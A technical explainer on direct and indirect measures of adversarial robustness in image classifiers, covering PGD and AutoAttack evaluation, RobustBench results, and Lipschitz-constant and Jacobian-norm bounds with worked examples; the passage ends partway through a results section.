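# Direct and indirect metrics of adversarial robustness in neural networks, and why proxies can fail

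## What direct and indirect robustness metrics measure

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a neural network to keep predicting correctly when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. A direct metric records how well the network predicts on inputs altered by an attack. An indirect metric, or proxy, measures some other property as a sign of robustness, such as how steeply the network's outputs change as its input changes. Proxies often take less computation than attacks, and some come with proofs. Whether they track robustness is a separate question, and a good deal of research since 2017 bears on it, most of it on image classifiers.

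### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, and computes a score for each class it knows. Write s(x, k) for the score of class k. The network predicts the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, the margin is

m(x) = s(x, y) − max over k ≠ y of s(x, k)

The margin is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong.

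Training requires a smoother measure of error. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p(x, k) = exp s(x, k) / Σ exp s(x, j), where the sum runs over all classes j. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −log p(x, y). This loss is close to zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

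An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the network misclassifies even though the perturbation δ is small. What counts as small depends on the threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Most work allows any δ whose size ‖δ‖ is at most the perturbation budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single colour value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights.

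### Three direct metrics

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated robustness as an optimisation problem with two layers. The inner layer belongs to the attacker, and its value at one image is the adversarial loss:

L_adv(x, y) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)

The average of this value over images is the network's adversarial loss. If the loss at an image stays below log 2 (about 0.69) for every allowed δ, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability, so the prediction cannot change. With K classes, a loss above log K means that the correct class has a probability below 1/K, so some other class must have a higher one. Between log 2 and log K, the loss alone does not determine whether the prediction is right.

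Robust accuracy counts correct predictions instead of measuring loss. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the fraction of data points that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation, so a single successful perturbation makes a data point count as a failure.

One can also leave the budget open and look for the smallest δ that changes the predicted class, called the minimal adversarial perturbation. A correctly classified image counts towards robust accuracy at budget ε exactly when the size of this perturbation, r(x), is larger than ε, so the values of r(x) for a whole test set give the robust accuracy at every budget rather than just one. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), which describes an IBM software library, uses an average of this kind called "empirical robustness". It divides the size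 of each perturbation that a given attack produced by the size of the image, then averages over the images on which the attack succeeded. This average leaves out the images that the attack could not break, so it means little without the attack's success rate.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues point out that computing exact robust accuracy within a norm ball is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, meaning that no efficient general algorithm is known. In practice, people run an attack instead.

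### How an attack produces the number

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. In the ℓ∞ version it works like this:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
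4. Project back into the allowed region by clipping any value that has moved more than ε from the original, or out of the valid range for pixels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keep the worst input found.

Attackers usually restart the procedure from several random points. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

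The loss has many local maxima as a function of the input, so there was no obvious reason to expect a method as simple as PGD to get close to the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had nearly equal losses, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find significantly better maxima, but acknowledged that isolated higher ones might exist.

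PGD can miss adversarial inputs even on a simple model, though. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, describe a linear classifier with three classes whose input is a single number. The attacker may move the input left or right by up to ε. The attacker's objective, the negative of the margin, rises in both directions, but the classifier makes a mistake only at the left end. A run that starts on the right climbs to the right end and stops at a correctly classified input. Half of all random starts fail this way, so two restarts succeed 75% of the time. The researchers then drew a million random linear classifiers of this size and found that PGD with two restarts broke 96.16% of the inputs that could be broken. Their remedy, MultiTargeted, aims at each wrong class in turn. With enough restarts, it provably finds the worst case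 on linear models, but the proof does not cover deep networks.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed PGD's failures on its fixed step size, the cross-entropy loss, and the practice of testing only with PGD and its weaker variants. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and check at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If it is not, they halve the step size and return to the best point so far. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a loss based on a rescaled margin. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network's outputs.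 The user does not have to set any parameters. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the ultimate attack.

Adversarial training uses PGD for defence. It adds the outer part of the optimisation problem, which is to choose network weights that minimise the average adversarial loss. At each training step, the trainer runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, then updates the weights as usual, but on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues used this method to train a network that kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

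RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such networks, tests them with AutoAttack and sets a fixed budget for each dataset. It excludes networks whose input gradients are generally zero, networks with random components, and networks that solve an optimisation problem at each prediction, because no standard attack measures their robustness reliably. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took 186 networks from RobustBench, and their averages are as follows.

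| Dataset and norm | Budget ε | Networks | Mean accuracy on unaltered images | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and budget. The two CIFAR-10 rows differ by 23 points, and Bunzel regards the ℓ2 budget as the weaker threat. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, an ordinarily trained network has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. The top entry as of April 2026 has 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack.

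### Where the line between direct and indirect runs

The terms come from Ou, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures*. They work on neural architecture search, in which an algorithm chooses a network's layers and connections. Robustness, for them, is the ability to predict when the input changes slightly. A direct metric measures that ability itself, and their example is the adversarial loss. An indirect metric approaches it by way of something else. The loss on unaltered images is no robustness metric at all, since nothing has perturbed the input. They list four indirect metrics that earlier architecture searches had used:

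- The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change. The searchers estimated it from the spectral norms of the weight matrices, that is, from the most that each matrix can stretch a vector.
- The Jacobian norm is the size of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input, taken at one point.
- The input loss landscape refers to the curvature of the loss around an image. Its measure is the size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which one can approximate by comparing gradients at nearby points.
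- A certified bound is a proved limit on what any allowed perturbation can do to the prediction.

A certified bound is hard to classify as indirect, because it is a theorem about predictions on perturbed inputs, which are what direct metrics measure. But a poor bound may come from a loose calculation rather than a fragile network, so it makes sense to keep it separate from measurements. CLEVER, a score from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), is also a borderline case. It estimates a lower bound on the minimal adversarial perturbation without running an attack. As Nicolae and colleagues describe the algorithm, it samples points around the image, records the steepest gradients of the score difference between two classes, extrapolates from those to a local Lipschitz constant, and divides the score difference at the image by that constant. CLEVER therefore estimates a direct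 quantity by an indirect method, and its accuracy depends on whether the sampled gradients reveal the steepest one.

The most obvious reason to use proxies is that they take less computation. The average input gradient norm, which Nicolae and colleagues call "loss sensitivity", takes one backward pass per image. In the configuration that Croce and Hein published, AutoAttack runs 100 steps of its first PGD variant on an image it fails to break, then 100 steps of the second against each of nine wrong classes. These steps take a thousand forward and backward passes before FAB starts, and Square Attack may add 5,000 queries.

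People also want a measure that does not depend on the attacker's skill. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) object that attack results vary with the algorithm and its settings and reveal little about the network itself. Their proxy measures how fast the predicted probabilities change along the input direction where they change fastest. Before running any attack, they use upper bounds on this sensitivity to rank four well-known architectures. From least to most robust, these are DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. They call this ranking a trend and add that trained weights and data can change the actual order.

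Some indirect metrics are also easier to optimise. A training or search algorithm can reduce a Jacobian norm by gradient descent, whereas robust accuracy is a count and has no useful gradient. The adversarial loss can also be minimised this way, but it needs a fresh attack for every update. Finally, a valid Lipschitz or certified bound covers every perturbation in the budget, including those no one has tried, whereas a failed attack does not show that other attacks would fail.

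### Why a direct measurement is still an estimate

The adversarial loss is a maximum, and the highest value an attack finds can never exceed it. Measured adversarial loss is therefore a lower bound on the true loss, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with ordinary test loss, which is an unbiased estimate. Errors in a test loss average out over many samples, but errors from a weak attack always make the network look more robust than it is, and adding test images does not correct them. The paper calls the gap between the true and the measured adversarial loss the network's "obscurity" to that attack. A good score can mean that adversarial examples are rare, or only that this attack has trouble finding them. One possible cause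 is gradient masking, in which the gradients carry no useful information.

On well-tested networks the gap can be modest. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the 46% measured in 2017 fell to 44.03% under MultiTargeted, and RobustBench lists 44.04% under AutoAttack. Small gaps can still change a ranking. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the network at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the original. An attack adapted to the added operation lowers MeanSparse's score to 73.10%, below the original's. Bunzel, who uses only AutoAttack, names MeanSparse the most robust network on that leaderboard.

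A newer general-purpose attack has also outperformed AutoAttack. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), it broke more images than AutoAttack on every robust network tested, on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A careless choice of software library can make a network look more robust than it is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared implementations of the step-adjusting PGD attack used in AutoAttack. The original code gave near-optimal results, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox gave drastically worse ones.

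A certified bound is a lower limit on robust accuracy, so the true value lies between it and the accuracy measured under attack. For one small network on RobustBench, these figures are 32.24% and 32.64%, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. Its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%. Croce and colleagues warn that certified bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks trained without certification in mind.

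Even with a perfect attack, measured robustness would contain another error, because the norm ball only approximates the set of changes that should not matter. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) separates the error due to the choice of allowed set from the error due to maximising a substitute loss. It treats the ball as too small, and the measured risk as therefore too low, because harmless-looking changes also exist outside the ball. The ball can also be too large. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the source of the 73.71% network, reports a test in which people also misclassified many of the adversarial images that this network got wrong. The attack had arguably changed what those images show, so it is unclear whether a robust classifier should return the original label.

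### What it means for a proxy to predict robustness

The claim that a proxy predicts robustness can mean at least three things. It may mean that the proxy's value for a network at one input guarantees that no adversarial example lies within some distance of that input. It may mean that networks with better proxy values have higher robust accuracy. Or it may mean that training a network to improve the proxy makes the network more robust.

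A proxy can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, dividing all of a network's scores by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, and therefore every minimal adversarial perturbation, but it also divides the Lipschitz constant and the Jacobian norm of the scores by ten. Anyone who ranks networks by the raw constant will prefer the rescaled copy, even though it is no more robust, and an optimiser that lowers the constant by shrinking the scores will not have improved robustness either. A valid bound is unaffected by the rescaling. If C is the fastest rate at which the correct class's lead over any other class can shrink, no perturbation smaller than m(x)/C can change the prediction, and rescaling divides both the margin m(x) and C by ten. The effects are harder to see in real proxies and real training, but the three claims still need separate evidence.

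Evidence about these metrics comes from several kinds of work. Proofs establish what a Lipschitz constant, curvature or a certificate implies about robustness at a single input. Comparing a certified bound with the result of an attack on the same network indicates how close the bound is to the true robustness. Case studies of defences broken by stronger attacks test both direct measurements and proxies. Training experiments and architecture searches show what happens when an algorithm optimises a proxy. To test how well proxies rank networks by robustness, studies compute proxies and robust accuracy on many trained networks and correlate the two.

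## Mathematical results on Lipschitz constants and Jacobian norms

An upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant can be used to prove that small perturbations won't change a prediction, while the Jacobian norm at one input can only be used to estimate robustness there. How well either quantity reflects robustness depends on the margin and on how the network behaves between the input and the nearest point where its prediction changes.

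### Global and local constants

Write s(x) for the vector of all class scores. Its global Lipschitz constant is

L = sup over u ≠ v of ‖s(u) − s(v)‖₂ / ‖u − v‖₂

where "sup" stands for the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches. A local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity with u and v restricted to one region, usually a ball around an image. It never exceeds the global constant, and it can only fall or stay level as the ball shrinks. Other norms can replace the ℓ2 norm, and the constant usually changes with them.

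Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that, for a function with one output, the Lipschitz constant on a convex region equals the largest gradient norm in that region. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a function with several outputs, the gradient is replaced by the Jacobian J(x), whose entry in row k and column i is the derivative of score k with respect to input value i. The gradient norm is replaced by the Jacobian's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The spectral norm at x is therefore a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any region around x, but it may be far below that constant if the network is steeper elsewhere in the region.

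Published Lipschitz constants have been too large even for single activation functions. Luo and colleagues prove that the constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax, where earlier papers had used 1. A value of 1 is still a valid upper bound, but a bound for a whole network multiplies the values of its layers, so using 1 for ten sigmoid layers would inflate the network's bound by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million.

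### Computing a Jacobian norm

A plain feedforward network alternates between weight matrices W₁, …, W_N and an activation function. The most common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. By the chain rule, the Jacobian at x is

J(x) = W_N D_{N−1} W_{N−1} … D₁ W₁

Each D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of one layer's activations at this x. For ReLU, every slope is 0 or 1. Nobody needs to multiply these matrices out in full, because backpropagation produces J(x) one row at a time:

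1. Run the network on x and store the slopes.
2. Take a row vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere.
3. Multiply it by the matrices in the formula from left to right, that is, from the output back to the input. The result is row k of J(x).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every class, then compute the norm of the assembled matrix.

Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, so ten for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet. Many papers use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm.

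Computing the input gradient of the loss takes only one backward pass. For the cross-entropy loss, the pass starts from p − e, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The input gradient is therefore J(x)ᵀ(p − e). When the network is nearly certain of the correct class, p − e is close to zero, so the input gradient can be tiny even though the Jacobian is large, which is enough for the two proxies to give conflicting estimates of robustness for the same image.

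In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) approximate the gradient norm during training to avoid a further backward pass. They move the image a distance of 0.001 in the attack direction and divide the resulting increase in loss by 0.001.

### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

The exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard to compute, so in practice people compute an upper bound. The simplest one treats each layer separately. When one layer feeds another, their constants multiply. When a network adds the outputs of two branches, as residual networks do, the constants add. ReLU has a constant of 1 and drops out of the product, so for a plain feedforward network the bound is

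L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_N‖₂

where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, find the spectral norm of each layer with a form of power iteration that relies on backpropagation:

1. Fill a vector u with random numbers from a normal distribution.
2. Rescale u to length 1.
3. Apply the layer, without its bias, to get v = Wu.
4. Differentiate half the squared length of v with respect to u. The result is WᵀWu, which becomes the new u.
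5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the length of u settles. It converges to the square of the spectral norm.

Each round amplifies the direction that the layer stretches most. The method suits convolutional layers, whose weight matrices are too large to write out. After a finite number of rounds, the estimate is slightly too low, which would invalidate a proof, so Tsuzuku and colleagues derive a correction to add. With a single random vector, the guaranteed probability that the correction suffices is only about 20%, but it quickly approaches 1 as the number of vectors grows.

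The product of the layers' spectral norms can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same signal as much as it can. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of a number as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each of its two weight matrices has a spectral norm of √2, so the bound is 2, but the true constant is 1 because the two ReLUs are never active at once. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) gives an extreme example, a ReLU network in which one layer passes on only those coordinates that the next layer multiplies by zero. The network's output is always zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, yet the norm of every layer can be arbitrarily large.

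LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) gives tighter bounds by treating the layers jointly. It relies on an activation's slope staying within known limits, which are 0 and 1 for ReLU. For any two inputs to the network, these limits imply a quadratic inequality relating the change in a neuron's input to the change in its output. LipSDP combines the inequalities of all neurons, each with a nonnegative weight, into one large matrix that also contains a number F. If the matrix is positive definite, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most √(1/F). A semidefinite program, which is an optimisation problem with this kind of matrix condition, finds the values of these weights that permit the largest F. However, LipSDP's running time grows very quickly with the number of layers.

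Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, split the large program into a sequence of small ones, one for each layer. Each passes the next a matrix that summarises the earlier layers, so the running time grows linearly with depth. The method also uses the fact that the input lies in a ball of radius δ. If a neuron receives the value v at the centre of the ball, and ℓ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the value it receives, then that value stays between v − δℓ and v + δℓ throughout the ball. When this interval lies entirely above or below zero, the slope of a ReLU is known exactly, which tightens the bound.

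Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on randomly generated networks with 128 neurons per layer and leaky ReLU activations, which have a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs. The table gives the bounds from the most accurate variant.

| | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 67.0 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| Local bound, radius 5 | 12.2 | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
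| Local bound, radius 1/5 | 1.61 | 8.5 × 10⁴ | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Local bound, radius 1/25 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | 0.000029 |
| Local bound, radius 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.0022 | 0.0000063 |
| Jacobian norm at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 0.0000063 |

The true local constant lies between the Jacobian norm and the local bound. In the smallest ball, the norm and the bound are almost equal for the networks with 5 and 60 layers. For the 60-layer network, the product of layer norms is larger than both by a factor of almost 10²⁷. Trained networks may behave differently from random ones, but the product bound clearly gets looser with depth, as Finlay and colleagues also warn.

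The exact local Lipschitz constant can be computed for small ReLU networks. When the set of active ReLUs is fixed, the network is a linear function with a constant Jacobian. The local Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest Jacobian norm among the activation patterns that occur in the region. A network with 20 ReLUs has at most about a million patterns, but one with 300 could have more than 10⁹⁰. Xu and Sivaranjani describe how Jordan and Dimakis (2020) avoided listing them all by writing the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable that is 0 or 1 can represent whether a ReLU is active, and the solver can discard whole groups of patterns that cannot contain the maximum.

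### The guaranteed radius

An upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant of the scores yields a proof of robustness. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the score of the correct class by a and the score of some other class by b. The correct class's lead over the other class then changes by a − b. Since (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), the size of this change is at most √2 times √(a² + b²), which is at most √2 times the length of the change in the whole score vector. By the definition of L, that length is at most L‖δ‖₂. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖₂. The smallest lead over any class is the margin m(x), so the minimal adversarial perturbation satisfies

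r(x) ≥ m(x) / (√2 L)

With a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz bound of 10, no perturbation shorter than about 0.21 can change the prediction. Tsuzuku and colleagues tighten this result for networks that end in a fully connected layer. They bound the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer, then multiply that bound by the distance between the weight vectors of the two classes. If the weight vectors are similar, a perturbation changes both classes' scores by similar amounts, so the margin between them changes little.

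A local Lipschitz constant L also gives a guarantee, provided the perturbed input stays inside the ball where the constant is valid. The guaranteed radius is then the smaller of the ball's radius and m(x)/(√2 L). Enlarging the ball raises the first limit but can also increase L, which lowers the second, so one can repeat the calculation for several balls and keep the largest guaranteed radius.

The guarantee is for the ℓ2 norm and is weak against attacks bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If the attacker shifts each by 8/255, the standard ℓ∞ budget, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 guarantee would need a radius that large to cover every perturbation within the budget.

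A similar argument bounds the adversarial loss. *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (Saito and Roy, 2018) quotes a result from earlier work on Parseval networks that the average adversarial loss is at most the average ordinary loss plus λΛε. Here Λ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network, and λ bounds that of the loss as a function of the network's output. For cross-entropy on the scores, λ is √2. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves a counterpart for squared error. If the ordinary training loss is R, the adversarial training loss is at most (√R + Lε)².

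More and colleagues also show why a low adversarial training loss may not carry over to new data. Suppose the labels contain random noise with variance σ², and the network fits the training labels so closely that R is below σ². On new data, no predictor can have an expected squared error below σ², even without an attacker. The robust generalization gap, measured here in loss, is then at least σ² − (√R + Lε)². For a network that has memorised noise, a smaller Lipschitz constant increases this guaranteed gap because it lowers the upper bound on adversarial training loss without changing the minimum loss on new data.

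The gap between the guaranteed radius and the true one depends largely on how L was calculated. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much the radius shrinks at each step for a convolutional network with ordinary training. Replacing the true global constant with their computed bound shrank the radius by a factor of 39.9, and using the global constant instead of the local one shrank it by another factor of 1.13. The radius from the local constant was 1.82 times smaller than the perturbation found by DeepFool, an attack that looks for small perturbations. The combined factor is about 80. The split is approximate because the team estimated the true constants from the steepest gradients it could find, but computing the constant accounted for by far the largest factor.

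### The first-order estimate

Jacobian norms and input gradients support a different calculation, which treats the network as linear near the image. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x. For a small perturbation,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g · δ

The attacker wants to make g · δ as large as possible with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. In the ℓ∞ norm, the best choice is to shift every input value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which gives ε times the sum of the absolute values of g, its ℓ1 norm. In the ℓ2 norm, the best choice points along g and gives ε‖g‖₂. In general the maximum is ε times the dual norm, written ‖g‖_*, so

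L_adv(x, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ε‖g‖_*

The choice of norm matters a great deal for images. If every one of the 3,072 entries of g has size 0.01, then ‖g‖₁ is about 31 and ‖g‖₂ is about 0.55. With a budget of 8/255, the predicted rise in the loss is about 0.96 for an ℓ∞ attacker and 0.017 for an ℓ2 attacker.

Finlay and colleagues derive this estimate and invert it to predict the size of the perturbation an attacker needs. If ℓ₀ is the lowest loss at which the image is misclassified, the estimated distance is (ℓ₀ − L(x, y)) / ‖g‖_*. They conclude that images with larger loss gradients are more vulnerable, though their derivation assumes a one-step attack. The estimate leaves out a term that grows with ε² and depends on the curvature of the loss. It is accurate for a small enough budget, but the gradient alone does not determine how small the budget must be. For this reason, Tsuzuku and colleagues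 reject gradient size as a measure of safety and insist on upper bounds.

### A one-dimensional example

A classifier with one input, x, and one score, tanh(kx), illustrates the difference between the two calculations. The tanh function is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1. The class is the sign of the score, so the decision boundary is at x = 0 and the true distance to it is |x|, whatever the value of k. The score is steepest at x = 0, where its slope is k, so k is the global Lipschitz constant. With one score there is no factor of √2, and the guaranteed radius is |tanh(kx)|/k. Dividing |tanh(kx)| by the slope at x, which is k(1 − tanh²(kx)), instead gives the first-order estimate of the distance.

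| k | x | True distance | Score ÷ Lipschitz constant | Score ÷ slope at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | about 1,100 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | about 110 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | about 10⁴¹ |

The guaranteed radius is valid in every row but is at most a fifth of the true distance. The slope-based estimates are far too optimistic because the score is almost flat at these inputs and steep elsewhere. Someone who looked only at the top two rows could still think both proxies work, since each ranks the two cases correctly and gets the ratio of 10 between them right.

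The bottom row breaks the pattern because its Lipschitz constant is ten times as large as the top row's and its guaranteed radius is a tenth as large, but the distance is the same. The classifiers with k = 5 and k = 50 assign the same class to every input, so their robust accuracy is identical at every budget. Rescaling all scores leaves the guaranteed radius unchanged, but increasing k shrinks it because tanh levels off at 1, so the score cannot grow in proportion to the Lipschitz constant.

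A local Lipschitz constant gives a much better bound here. For k = 50 and x = 1, a ball of radius 0.9 runs from 0.1 to 1.9, and the steepest slope in it is about 0.009, at the left end. The score divided by that slope is about 110, but the bound holds only inside the ball, so the proof covers 0.9 of the true distance of 1.

The example also shows why one cannot find the global constant by measuring gradients at the data. If the data sit at x = −1 and x = 1 and k is 5, the largest measured gradient is about 0.0009, roughly 5,500 times smaller than the true constant. Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest gradient over a training set can be a gross underestimate. CLEVER can have the same problem because it also relies on sampled gradients.

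### Robust networks with large constants

Liang and Huang describe why people penalise large layer norms. Large norms are thought to give the network a large global Lipschitz constant, which gives it large local constants near the data, so that its output changes sharply there and attacks succeed. They dispute the first two steps. Their network with arbitrarily large norms and a constant output is a counterexample to the first. For the second, they prove that a perfectly robust network can have an arbitrarily large global constant.

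The proof assumes that any two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, so the balls of radius ε around them do not overlap. A function that equals the correct label throughout each ball is then continuous on the union of the balls, and by the universal approximation theorem, some neural network comes within 0.1 of it everywhere on that set. Rounding the network's output to the nearest label gives 100% robust accuracy. To make the network's Lipschitz constant large, Liang and Huang add two regions far from all the data and require the outputs on them to differ by at least 1. As the gap between the regions shrinks to zero, the slope between them grows without limit, while predictions on real data stay the same.

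This result shows that such networks exist, but leaves open whether training finds them. Computing the global Lipschitz constant over valid images only would exclude the steep part of this construction, which lies outside the range of valid pixel values. But the restriction would not fix the problem in general, because the tanh classifier is steep between the two classes, and its steepness is also harmless there. Robustness depends on how steep the network is within the attacker's reach.

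Liang and Huang build on *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), which showed that under a similar separation condition, some function has small local Lipschitz constants and a robust accuracy of 100%. Constructing that function requires knowing the data distribution, whereas Liang and Huang prove that a neural network can reach 100%. Yang and colleagues also found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are much further apart than twice the usual budgets, in both the training set and the test set. On this account, overlapping classes do not explain the low robust accuracy of current networks.

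Liang and Huang then trained four architectures on CIFAR-10, both in the ordinary way and with three forms of adversarial training, and compared the ℓ∞ norms of the layers. For a convolutional layer, they calculate this norm exactly by summing the absolute values of all weights that feed each output channel and taking the largest sum. The adversarially trained networks had much higher robust accuracy, but their layer norms were similar to those of the ordinary networks or larger, and were especially large in ResNet and SENet. Choosing the network with smaller layer norms would therefore have been no better than chance at identifying the more robust one, and often worse.

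The team also tested whether shrinking the norms helps. Their method, norm decay, adds β times the average layer norm to the training loss. They compared it with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and with singular value clipping, which caps the spectral norm of each layer. Every network trained with these penalties had practically zero robust accuracy at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, so the comparison uses AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255. These are the results for norm decay with the ℓ∞ norm.

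| Architecture | Robust accuracy, no penalty | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 60.8% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 38.9% | 20.0% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 37.6% | 28.6% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 27.9% | 23.2% |

The strong penalty reduced robust accuracy in all four architectures, by up to 17 points, although accuracy on unaltered images stayed about level or rose. The weak penalty made little difference except in RegNet, where it did harm. However, singular value clipping raised ResNet's robust accuracy from 37.0% to 43.2% at one setting. The paper gives a single figure per setting, so differences of a few points may be noise.

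Norm decay did not cover the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signal between other layers, and in some runs their norms grew very large, apparently offsetting the shrinkage elsewhere. Liang and Huang therefore capped these norms at 5 after every training step and repeated the experiment. Robust accuracy stayed roughly at the unpenalised level with weak penalties and fell with strong ones. Their explanation is that smaller norms make it harder for the network to become flat around the data while still fitting it, but this remains a guess because they did not measure local Lipschitz constants.

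They also ran AutoAttack on a published CIFAR-10 network whose convolutional layers all have a spectral norm of at most 1. Its robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was 8.4%, compared with 59.5% for the best networks of the time. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the network's design limits ℓ2 stretching, and this budget allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74.

### Measured constants and attack results

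Other experiments have found smaller constants and greater robustness together. Saito and Roy trained DenseNet image classifiers with mean squared error instead of cross-entropy and kept everything else the same. The Lipschitz bounds of the convolutional layers were up to three times smaller, and accuracy under attack was higher in most of their tests. However, results varied too much between attacks for the size of the improvement to be meaningful. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, the network trained with squared error kept 60.8% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD but only 24.0% under ten larger steps of a similar attack. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 24.0%, and the 40-step attack evidently missed many adversarial examples. Changing the loss may also change the scale of the scores, which changes Lipschitz bounds without affecting decisions.

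Xu and Sivaranjani provide cleaner evidence, on a small scale. They trained two identical networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. One was trained normally and the other with an added penalty on its Jacobian norm. Both classified at least 98% of unaltered test images correctly. They computed local Lipschitz bounds at 20 sampled inputs and separately ran ℓ2 PGD attacks on the test set.

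| Radius | Mean local bound, ordinary | Mean local bound, penalised | Misclassified under PGD, ordinary | Misclassified under PGD, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

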